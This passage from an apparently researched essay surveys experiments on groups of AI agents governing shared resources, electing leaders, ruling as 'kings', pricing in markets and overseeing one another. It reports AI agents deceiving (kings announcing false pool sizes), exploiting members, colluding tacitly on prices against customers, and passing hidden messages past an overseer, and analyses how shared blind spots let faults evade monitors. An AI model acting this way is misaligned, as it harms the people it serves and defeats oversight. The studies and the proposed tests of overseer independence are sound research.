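Many of the proposed removal laws went further than necessary. The shrunken lake could still feed four agents if they kept it well stocked, but 91 of the 118 removal proposals would have removed at least two members, often including the agent that proposed it. Agents facing removal voted in favour only 6% of the time, and those who would have stayed did so only 18% of the time. The only one of the 91 laws to pass removed four of the five agents, including the one that proposed it, and three of those four voted for it. That group was the only one to succeed in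 the poorest lake under an ordinary majority vote.

The way a law was presented also affected how the models voted. Rehm took a law from one of the runs and asked the models to vote on different versions of it. When the preview named an agent who would be removed immediately, 8% of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen only in a later round, and so did not appear in the preview, 55% were. Most voters mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so they had not simply missed the danger. Showing them the full program instead of a summary lowered support for the two versions to 4% and 35%.

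This partly fits Buchanan and Tullock's idea that people agree more easily on a rule before they know whom it will hurt. When the ballot did not say whom a later removal would affect, agents supported it about equally whether the victim would be themselves or someone else. Naming the victim cut support by 39 points if it was the voter and by 5.5 points if it was another agent. But delay mattered more than anonymity. A law that would immediately remove one unnamed agent won only 15% of votes. A group might do well to agree on a procedure for shortages while fish are still plentiful. It would also need to watch for members who disguise an attack on a rival as a rule that takes effect only if some condition is met later.

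A single sentence in the prompt could have just as large an effect. When fish were scarce, 34% of agents accepted their own removal. Reminding them of their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and advising them to pursue their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. Owners have an obvious reason to tell their agents to pursue their own interest, so a constitution that works when developers write all the instructions might fail once owners add their own.

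Refusing to expel a blameless member is not necessarily a fault. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 points when the prompt required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning for removal, which many people would find reassuring. Outside the game, a group could also look for other solutions, such as reducing each agent's needs.

### When punishment costs the punisher

Penalties in GovSim-SelfGovern cost nothing to impose, but in many settings somebody has to pay for them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the same choice as Gürerk's human subjects, between a group with punishment and one without. Seven agents played 15 rounds. Each round, an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's fund, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. A member of the group with punishment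 could then spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one as a reward. The agents could not talk.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 18.3 | Not given |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
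| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before they answer, mostly contributed less than the others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily bring cooperation and may undermine it. In their results, however, o3-mini's average contribution rose as it reasoned harder, although its earnings fell, so other differences between the models may explain part of the gap. The more cooperative models also used a different method from people, who punished more often than they rewarded. GPT-4o never punished.

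Results for newer models are also mixed on whether reasoning helps. In Rehm's poorest lake, longer reasoning helped five of the eight models, but groups of Qwen 3.5 Flash lasted only 2.8 rounds with it, compared with 10.4 without. In the energy experiment, greater reasoning effort made Gemini much more careful with the reserve but did not reliably change the behaviour of GPT or Grok.

*Internal vs. External*, which compared rules that agents wrote with rules found by an outside search, is also relevant to punishment. Six copies of one model could amend their rules by majority vote every ten turns, while an overseer regularly eliminated the weakest agent. In the common-fund game, groups scored 0.34 without rules, 0.38 with their own rules and 0.47 with the search's rules, out of a maximum of about 0.6. The search's rules also did better in a game about gathering materials for building projects,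 but made no clear difference in a trading game.

In 29 of the 30 self-governing runs, the agents adopted penalties, though nothing enforced them. They never adopted anything like the search's rule that members should pay to punish each other, but only the ten runs of the common-fund game offered an explicit punishment action. Even under the search's rule, no agent in that game ever spent a token on punishment. The threat may have worked so well that nobody had to carry it out, or the search's rules may have succeeded mainly because they required every agent to contribute all 10 tokens each round and the agents obeyed.

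That obedience hurt the groups when the game changed. In one variation, the fund shrank by a quarter instead of growing by half, so if six agents each put in 10 tokens, they each got back 7.5. Groups with the search's rules kept contributing and scored 0.48, while groups without rules scored 0.51 and groups that wrote their own scored 0.54. The search's rules did better in the game they were designed for, but agents left to themselves could adjust when the game changed.

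### Leaders who can only persuade

A group that struggles to pass laws might still follow a leader. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*. In each group of eight, four agents stood as candidates, with assigned characters that ranged from altruistic to competitive. Before every harvest they proposed policies and the other four agents voted. The winner's policy then guided the group, but each agent still chose its own catch. (*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to seize everything left in the pool, which is a very different kind of power.)

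Groups with elected leaders caught 55% more in total and lasted 129% longer than groups without leaders. The leader's character seems to have mattered more than the election. In the GPT-4o runs with honest agents, groups without a leader lasted an average of 1.9 of the six cycles, and groups with elected leaders lasted 4.5. Groups with a permanent leader who cared about the others lasted 5.8 cycles, while those with a permanent competitive leader lasted only 1.1. Voting may help mainly by protecting groups from the worst leaders, since competitive candidates often received no votes.

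Even this is uncertain, because Faulkner and colleagues gave characters only to leaders and candidates, so the groups without leaders had no agent instructed to care about the group. To find out what elections add, researchers would have to compare groups that have the same characters and differ only in whether they vote.

### What would settle more

Together, the studies modestly support the idea that AI agents can govern a shared resource themselves when restraint benefits all of them and software enforces the rules at no cost. The support is much weaker when some agents must lose out or pay for enforcement. The agents could often write a suitable rule but had more trouble adopting it in time.

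Most of this evidence comes from groups in which every agent runs on the same model. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes GovSim's groups as five agents using the same model, and each of Rehm's groups also uses a single model. Copies may cooperate easily because they reason alike, or they may all make the same mistake at once, so it is hard to say which way this biases the results. In practice, five agents with different owners would probably run on several models and have conflicting instructions. Only GovSim's test with a selfish newcomer and Willis and colleagues' simulation of a mixed population come close to those conditions.

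The samples are small too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 52.5% to 75%, after correction for six comparisons, a study would need roughly 105 independent runs in each group, and Rehm had 40. More runs of the same eight models would not show how other models behave. Many of the models in these studies are small or old, and none is among the strongest available in late 2026. The games' twelve rounds are also enough for agents to empty a lake, but too few to show whether a rule outlasts the agents that made it, as Törbel's limit on cows outlasted the villagers who agreed to it.

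A better experiment would separate the effects of who writes a rule, what the rule requires, and who enforces it. Researchers could fill each fishery with strong models from several developers and give each agent private instructions from a different owner. Some groups would write their own rules. Each of the others would receive an exact copy of one of those groups' rules, without a vote. In half the groups of each kind, software would apply the penalties, and in the other half, agents would have to pay to punish rule-breakers. The games would run for hundreds of rounds, with agents leaving and joining, and the lake would shrink without warning partway through.

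If groups followed rules they had chosen better than identical rules imposed from outside, taking part in the choice would have value beyond the content of the rules. If it made no difference who wrote the rules but free enforcement helped greatly, owners should worry less about voting procedures and more about who controls the software. The shrinking lake would show whether self-governing groups can adapt when real interests conflict. If groups with several owners collapsed where groups of copies had survived, we could learn little about a plural world from most of the successes so far.

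## Whether rulers or competing centres serve groups of AI agents better

If a group cannot agree on who should lose out, it could let one agent decide, or split into smaller groups with separate leaders so that anyone who dislikes a leader can leave for another. Researchers have tried both with AI agents. The main experiment on rulers copies an older experiment with people.

### Kings among people

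Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, put 280 students into groups of four and gave about half of the groups a shared pool of $120. Each player could take up to $30 from the pool but kept only a third of what they took. The four players then split whatever was left equally. A player who took $3 therefore received $1 but lost 75 cents from their share of the pool, for a net gain of 25 cents, while the other three lost 75 cents each. Each player earned $30 if nobody took anything and $10 if everyone took the maximum.

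In some groups all four players chose at the same time. In others, three chose first and the fourth saw what they had taken before choosing. This last player was either a "boss", who could take up to $30 like the others, or a "king", who could take everything that was left.

Groups with a boss did not earn significantly less than groups of equals, although there were only eight groups of one kind and nine of the other. Groups with a king did earn significantly less. On average, the three "peasants" left about $70 in the pool and the king took about $48 of it. The peasants also took more than players in groups of equals did, so part of the loss occurred before the king chose.

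Kings took much less in another version of the game with the same possible payoffs. Players started with their own money and decided how much to put into a common fund. On balance, kings took only 63 cents of what the peasants had put in. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity, since peasants leave the king better off than at the start when they contribute, and worse off when they take from a full pool. *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2012) also reports that groups with unequal power did worse when taking from a pool than when contributing to one.

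These kings played only once, so they had no future income to protect. But Cox, Sadiraj and Walker found signs that unequal power also does harm in repeated games (*Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*, 2024).

### The same game with AI agents

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (May 2026) describes SovSim, a simulation that keeps these payoffs but has four copies of one model play for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 is left, the pool is permanently lost. The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

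| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The survival rate was on average 53% lower in groups with a boss, and 77% lower in groups with a king, than in groups of equals. GPT-4o was the exception and survived every run under both, although one in five of its runs with a king failed when the researchers made its answers more random. In five further models, the survival rate fell by 12% with a boss and 68% with a king. The harm from a king therefore looks fairly general, while the harm from a boss depends heavily on the model. These results give some support to a centre with limited powers, since the boss could take no more than anyone else.

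The samples are even smaller than they look, because the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer every time, and several models produced identical results in all five runs.

Most of these kings also reduced their own earnings. If the peasants leave $84 in the pool, a king who takes $15 earns $22.25, and the pool grows back to $120. A king who takes all $84 earns $28 but leaves nothing for the remaining rounds. In a separate test, all six models in the table chose the sustainable strategy over the quick gain at least 92% of the time, so they could tell which one paid better. GPT-4o's kings took modest amounts for 11 rounds and then about $75 in the last, explaining that they no longer needed to preserve the pool for future rounds. Their earlier restraint seems to have depended at least partly on expecting to rule for longer.

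Fear of a ruler can also do damage. GPT-5 took an average of about 37% of what the others had left, whether it was a boss or a king. But its peasants took more than their sustainable share in 64% of their decisions, compared with 8% for workers under a boss, and they usually started within the first two rounds. Like the students, they seem to have expected restraint to be pointless under a king.

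In another variant, the king could announce a false figure for the size of the pool before the peasants chose. Kings from the six models did so in 108 of 115 rounds, though the prompt came close to encouraging this by stating that the figure did not need to be true. The pools did not collapse noticeably sooner, but the kings got a larger share.

A defender of the singleton could accept all of this, because the prompts gave each ruler a formula for its own payoff and no duty towards the others. The results therefore concern self-interested rulers, not aligned ones. They still suggest that testing a model with limited power can fail to predict how it will rule with more, since groups of GPT-5 always kept the pool going as equals and under a boss, but never under a king.

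### A ruler that means well

The nearest evidence on well-meaning rulers comes from Faulkner and colleagues' fishing groups, whose leaders could persuade but not compel. With GPT-4o, the total catch was 221 units under a permanent leader who cared about the others, 179 under elected leaders, 118 without a leader and 101 under a permanent competitive leader. The groups that lasted longer caught more, and those with the caring leader shared their catch most evenly.

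These figures give a rough idea of how sure people would need to be before giving up elections. If a permanent leader could be either caring or competitive, the expected catch is higher than with elections only when the chance of a caring leader is above about 65%. In groups of 20 agents running GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives 83%. A leader with real power could do more damage than one who only gives advice, which would raise the threshold, but such a leader could also do more good, for example by stopping agents that ignore the advice.

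A ruler who cares about the group may still not rule well. Faulkner and colleagues cite an earlier simulation called Port of Mars, in which less altruistic leaders kept a colony alive longer, possibly because they were better at pressing the others to contribute. Letting one agent enact laws alone also did not reliably help in Rehm's poorest lake.

### Historical governments as teams of agents

If every agent wants the same thing, nobody needs protection from the ruler, so the choice of structure depends only on which one gets the work done. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, April 2026) compared seven historical governments on this basis.

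Each team of agents followed a procedure modelled on one government. In the versions based on Qin-Han China, the Soviet Union and the Mongol Empire, each agent passes its work down a chain of command. In the Tang China version, a reviewer can send a plan back for revision before six ministries carry it out. The United States version has five checkpoints. In the Edo Japan version, a coordinator hands work to four domains that act independently, and in the Athenian version, seven citizens vote on each proposal. The teams attempted 23 short office tasks, such as drafting emails and managing calendars, and 104 longer, multi-step tasks. The percentages are average scores.

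| Model | Best on short tasks | Single agent on short tasks | Best on long tasks | Single agent on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | Tang, 88% | 31% | Qin-Han, 50% | 45% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Mongol, 67% | 22% | Soviet, 56% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Edo, 88% | 64% | Qin-Han, 25% | 20% |

Each of the three models did best on short tasks under a different government. All three did best on long tasks under chains of command, but only by small margins. Each combination had a single run, so some of these rankings could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

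With Kimi, the Tang reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 short tasks ran out of steps before it approved any plan. In the American version, a rejection usually ended the task, and this version came last among the seven governments in three of the six comparisons. The experiment could measure the drawbacks of such checks but not their main benefit, because no agent in it had a reason to abuse its position.

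### How the freedom to leave restrains a centre

*The Delegation Dilemma*, published in October 2026, assumes the opposite, that every leader is selfish. Its mathematical model shows when the freedom to leave is enough to protect a group's members.

An agent on its own pays a fee of 1 each round. Members of a group split a single fee equally, but every member except the leader, called the centre, also loses 0.6 a round by giving up control of its own decisions. In a group of two, the ordinary member loses 1.1 a round (half the fee plus 0.6) and would be better off alone. In a group of three, each ordinary member loses about 0.93, so three is the smallest group worth joining.

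The centre can exploit a member by taking 0.4 from it in every round. Members cannot leave during a five-round period, but an exploited member leaves when the period ends. The whole game has a 1% chance of stopping after each round, so exploiting one member for a full period is worth about 1.96, slightly less than five times 0.4.

This raises the centre's later costs. When a group of *m* agents loses one, the centre's share of the fee rises from 1/*m* to 1/(*m* − 1), an increase of 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) per round. At the start of a period, the centre can expect about 95 rounds after the period ends, so the departure costs it roughly 95 times that increase.

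| Group size | Rise in the centre's fee per round | Expected cost of exploiting one member | Expected cost if exploited members leave half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 15.8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 0.033 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 0.024 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

A centre makes no net gain from exploiting a member as long as its expected loss is above 1.96. The threat of leaving therefore protects members in groups of up to seven. If exploited members leave only half the time, perhaps because they do not always notice, the maximum group size falls to five. Thirty agents in groups of three to seven need 5 to 10 centres. If all 30 belonged to one group, its centre would gain about 18 times as much from exploiting a member as it lost when that member left.

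In this example, agents pay only a little more under several honest centres than under one. Thirty independent agents pay a total of 30 a round. A single honest centre would reduce this to 18.4, and five honest centres with six agents each would reduce it to 20. But an exploited member always pays more than it would alone, however large the group.

The maximum safe group size also depends on how soon members can leave. If they could leave after every round instead of every fifth, groups of up to 16 would be safe. If they had to stay for 20 rounds, the maximum would be three. Long contracts that tie AI agents to a platform would therefore weaken the agents' protection.

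Like Brennan and Buchanan's Leviathan, the model leaves out any goodwill by the ruler. It also leaves out courts, audits and reputation, any of which could make larger groups safe. Within these limits, the argument for several centres is that a selfish centre with many members has little reason to care about losing one of them. This argument does not depend on local knowledge or differences in taste.

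### What thirty agents did

The researchers then had 30 copies of GPT-6 Luna play under these rules, each instructed to maximise its own payoffs. Five runs began with all the agents under one centre, and five began with all of them independent. Each run lasted 20 periods, and between periods agents could leave their group, join another or offer to lead a new one.

At least two groups of three to seven agents coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods, but the agents spent only about a quarter of their time in groups of that size. Some groups grew to as many as 14 agents, lost the members their centres had exploited, and then filled up again.

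Cooperation saved money overall, but the centres captured 92% of the gains in the runs that began with independent agents and 104% in the runs that began with one centre. A share above 100% means that the ordinary members, as a group, ended up worse off than if they had stayed alone. Even after the first period, centres exploited their members 53% of the time in the runs that began with one centre, compared with 42% in the others. With only five runs of each kind, this difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that starting with one centre may have lasting effects even when everyone is free to leave.

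The researchers also showed 1,988 of the centres' decisions to GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model. Sol chose to start exploiting at least one more member in 41.8% of them, compared with 31.8% for Luna. The two models were about equally willing to become centres, so an agent's willingness to lead was a poor guide to how it would treat its members. Sol's answers did not affect the game, and members of an all-Sol group might also be quicker to distrust a centre.

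### When members are easy to replace

According to the model, centres with three to seven agents should not exploit anyone, but in groups of that size Luna began new exploitation in 21% of its decisions and Sol in 31%. A likely reason appears in their explanations of the cases where only Sol chose to exploit. Luna mostly wrote about the higher fees that would follow if a member left, while Sol mostly wrote about the new or returning members who would replace them.

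In the model, nobody replaces a member who leaves. If a newcomer instead takes the empty place after one period, the centre of a group of seven pays the higher fee for only five rounds. This costs it about 0.11, while exploitation still brings in 1.96. Even in a group of three, the cost is only 0.78. The place would have to stay empty for about 200 rounds to deter the centre of a group of seven.

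Centres found replacements for agents that left partly because newcomers could not see how a centre had treated others and had to learn from their own experience. Agents that had left could also often return. A public record of each centre's conduct might keep places empty for longer.

Leaving together would be a stronger threat. If all six ordinary members of a group of seven left whenever the centre exploited any of them, the centre would have to pay the whole fee itself. About 16 rounds alone would then be enough to make exploitation unprofitable, even if the centre had exploited all six. But every member, including those the centre had treated well, would have to know how the others were treated and be willing to leave over it. On a commercial platform, an owner with thousands of agents could make this threat alone, while small owners would need some way to organise.

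These experiments do not directly compare a ruler with competing centres. Nobody could leave a SovSim king, while everyone in the delegation experiment could eventually leave, including the agents that began under one centre. A direct test would give the same agents the same task, with some groups under a single permanent centre and others free to move between several centres. In both kinds of group, the researchers would tell some centres to serve their members and others to serve themselves, without telling the members which. If single centres that served their members did only slightly better than competing ones, and selfish single centres did far worse, people would need to be very sure of a ruler's motives before choosing one.

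## How well-behaved agents can produce bad group outcomes

Centres that serve their members can still do harm together, and so can agents that do exactly what their owners ask. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Each followed its own rules, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Copies without this training failed in only 2.

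In a conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them and worse for none. The emptied fishery is one example, and war is a more serious one. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which language models ran eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated, even when they started from a neutral position and had peaceful options.

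Collusion is cooperation at somebody else's expense. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite an estimate that margins over the wholesale price then rose by 28% in areas with two competitors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) notes that margins rose only where both competitors had adopted the software. That suggests the programs were responding to each other, since a program that was simply better at pricing should have helped a single adopter too.

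More capable agents should have less trouble with miscoordination, because two cars that can communicate can agree on which side of the road to use. But Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents improve, since in both cases the agents' goals work against the result people want.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Firms that want to keep prices high face a version of the fishery problem. Lee simulates a market in which four firms each pay 1 to make a unit. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20 a round. If one firm cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each. Competition should therefore drive the price down to about 1.33, where no firm can gain by changing its price alone. Human cartels try to prevent this by agreeing not to compete, which is usually illegal.

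In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed that simple learning programs could keep prices high without any agreement. Using only information from earlier rounds, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, and then to return to the high price. But training took a very long time, and a competitor could easily exploit the programs. Other economists argued that some of the high prices arose only because the programs had not explored enough alternatives.

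Language models come already trained, so they avoid the first of these obstacles. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents saw each other's prices but could not communicate, and were told only to maximise long-run profit. In tests with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.79. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92, so customers paid about 22% more than under competition. The firms' profits were also about 22% higher.

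Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on prices. In earlier tests with GPT-4, agents charged more when the prompt repeated the importance of profit than when it mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Part of the reason may be that some agents wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid a price war. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set higher prices. A shopkeeper using such an agent could therefore overcharge customers without intending to, and a court looking for an agreement might find none. *Institutional AI* found that enforced penalties reduced collusion in a simulated market.

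Using models from different companies does not reliably solve the problem either. Lee put small models from four companies into markets of four firms. On a scale from 0% for competitive profits to 100% for monopoly profits, all-Claude markets reached 79%, all-Gemini markets 72% and all-DeepSeek markets 24%. All-GPT markets gained nothing because their prices rose so high that customers stopped buying. Among the mixed markets, only the one with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, tended to make a market more collusive.

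Gemini also earned less than Claude or DeepSeek in the mixed markets, because they undercut it slightly and took its customers. A regulator that punished only the first firm to raise prices would miss the firms that gained most. Lee used each company's cheapest model, set to reason as little as possible, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models.

### A bias that appeared only in the group

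A group of agents can also develop a preference that nobody gave it. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes a naming game played by 24 copies of a model. In each round, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, and both gained points if the letters matched. Each agent remembered only its last five rounds and did not know it belonged to a group. The whole group still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested.

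If the agents had no preference, every letter would have been equally likely to win. Some letters won far more often than others, even in groups of models that had shown no clear preference on their first turn. With only two letters, a preference appeared by the third round. After one pair of failed rounds, agents chose the letter M 85% of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Once a letter had a small lead, agents saw it more often and were more likely to repeat it.

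The agents therefore had some bias from the start. They reacted unevenly to certain histories, which a test of their first choice could not reveal. A developer might find such a bias by testing a single agent with many invented histories, but would have to know which ones to try.

A minority could also overturn an established convention. When Ashery and colleagues added enough agents that always used the other letter, the whole group switched. Fewer were needed when the established letter was the one the group was less inclined to choose. The models are now old and the letters were harmless, but the same process could settle which customers a group of agents trusts or what fee it treats as normal.

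### Bad terms that people did not notice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives the full results of the December 2025 marketplace with the broken bike. The agents negotiated in four parallel runs. In two of them, everyone had a Claude Opus 4.5 agent, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers, in a market where the median price was only $12.

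People rated the two models' deals as about equally fair. They also ranked their results from all four runs without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so better instructions might not have helped people with the weaker model.

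The participants were volunteers from one company, and the only deals they carried out with real goods came from a run in which every agent was Opus. Even so, the result weakens the argument that people can protect themselves by leaving a bad centre, since they would first have to notice that it was bad. Anthropic could see the disadvantage because it ran the same market several times with different agents. A customer sees only one deal, so an outside body would probably have to make the comparison.

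### When overseers share a blind spot

A plural order relies on some agents to check others, and these overseers could collude too. In one study that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 managed 26% of the time to pass hidden messages to another model without an equally capable overseer noticing. Overseers can also fail together without colluding if they share the same weakness.

As in the earlier example of four safeguards, a shared weakness can undo most of the benefit of having several overseers. Suppose each of five overseers misses 10% of all faults. Half of these are faults that all five miss because of a shared blind spot, and their other misses are independent. About one fault in 20 then gets past all five, compared with one in 100,000 if all their misses were independent.

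| Number of overseers | All miss a fault, if independent | All miss a fault, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 19 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |

When the overseers share a blind spot, the second one provides almost all the benefit. The other three add very little, however good they are at finding the remaining faults.

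The 5% is invented, but it is close to a measured figure. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

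Kohli estimates how many independent votes such a panel is worth with the formula *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. *φ* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people chose it, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

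Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they are more likely to make the same ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Together, the three models provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models tend to have more similar errors.

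In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On one of these, all 37 chose the same one of nine possible wrong answers. Difficulty alone could explain why models fail the same questions, but not why they choose the same wrong answer.

### How alike the models' answers are

Models also give similar answers when there is no correct one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists on a scale where 1 is an exact match. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

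*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found this evidence weaker than it looked, because two answers to the same request will always be somewhat alike. Even among answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8, the level that had counted as convergence. The original pairs passed that level two to three times as often, so some unexplained similarity remains. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how similar people's answers would be, so their work can't show whether models are more alike than people. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt made the answers more varied.

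For oversight, it matters more whether models fail together than whether they sound alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions. Similarity in the meaning of models' answers did not predict which pairs would give the same wrong answers. A measure based on file compression did somewhat better. If two models' answers share many patterns, compressing them together produces a much smaller file than compressing them separately. The pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as much shared error above chance as the most similar pairs. The relationship was fairly weak, so the measure could help someone choose which models to test together but could not replace the test.

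### Diversity, circuit breakers and the comparison with one ruler

Choosing overseers from different companies is not enough to make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation between errors was 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between the two.

Mixing strong models with weaker ones gave more independent judgments. Six leading models were worth 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small models that anyone can download raised this to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the majority vote of all eleven was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. If any overseer can stop an action, weak ones will cause many false alarms. It might be better to use them to send doubtful cases to people. Kohli estimates that ten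 people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of questions, although the comparison favours people because their majority defined the correct answer.

Another remedy is a circuit breaker, like the automatic halts in DeepMind's design for agent markets. In the fishery, a lock could close the harbour once the total catch reached 50 tonnes. The lock would work even if all five overseers had misjudged the stock, because it would rely on a scale, which does not share a language model's blind spots. But someone has to know in advance what to measure and where to set the limit. A breaker triggered by sudden price changes would have missed the collusion between pricing agents, whose prices can stay high and steady, and no obvious alarm would have gone off in Anthropic's marketplace.

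Defenders of many centres can also reply that a single sovereign system has the same blind spot everywhere. In the example, one overseer misses one fault in 10, while five with a shared blind spot miss one in 20. The five are still better, but their advantage has shrunk from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of two, and a single system could match them if better testing halved its miss rate. The sovereign could also employ several different checkers, although they could not overrule it.

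Whether shared errors favour a single ruler depends on what the centres are for. If five centres check the same action, shared errors are bad because the centres no longer back each other up. If instead each centre controls something so dangerous that one mistake would be a disaster, shared errors reduce the chance that at least one centre fails. With the same numbers, that chance is about 41% if the failures are independent and 28% with the shared blind spot. However, independent centres are less likely to all fail at once, which matters if the survivors could contain the damage or help people recover.

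### How to measure whether the centres are independent

The most direct test would be to give every centre's overseers the same cases, with known faults planted in them. Researchers would record how often each centre missed a fault and how often all missed the same one, then compare the joint rate with the rate expected if misses were independent. They should do this separately for easy and hard faults, because difficulty alone makes failures coincide. They should also test each overseer with the instructions, memory and tools its centre gives it, since these may make copies of one model less alike or separate models more alike.

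An average correlation can be misleading. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority's decisions get worse. Tests that use ordinary faults may also miss a shared blind spot that an attacker would look for on purpose. One team could design faults to get past a single centre, then count how many the other centres caught. If the others missed most of them, people should treat the centres as one when they estimate the risk of an attack.

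Such a test could reveal a large shared blind spot quickly, but it would take much longer to show that there was none. If all the centres missed the same one fault in every 20, a hundred planted faults would produce about five joint misses. If 3,000 faults produced none, researchers could be 95% confident only that the rate of joint misses was below about one in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that it was below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 faults without a joint miss, and they would have to start again whenever the centres switched models.

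## Who enforces the rules, and against whom

Independent overseers may catch more violations, but catching an agent achieves little unless someone can then stop it or impose a penalty that matters to it or its owner.

### What a penalty has to cost

A self-interested agent compares the gain from breaking a rule with the penalty it can expect. If *g* is the gain, *p* the chance of detection and *s* the sanction, the threat deters the agent only if *p* × *s* is at least *g*. For example, if the agent can gain 10 and inspectors catch a fifth of all violations, the sanction has to be at least 50.

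A sanction deters an agent only to the extent that someone can collect it. If the agent has paid a deposit of 20 and can abandon its identity and return under another name, it cannot lose more than 20, however large the official fine. Inspectors then have to catch half of all violations, instead of a fifth, to deter them. A good reputation works like a further deposit, because an agent that abandons it has to build a new one.

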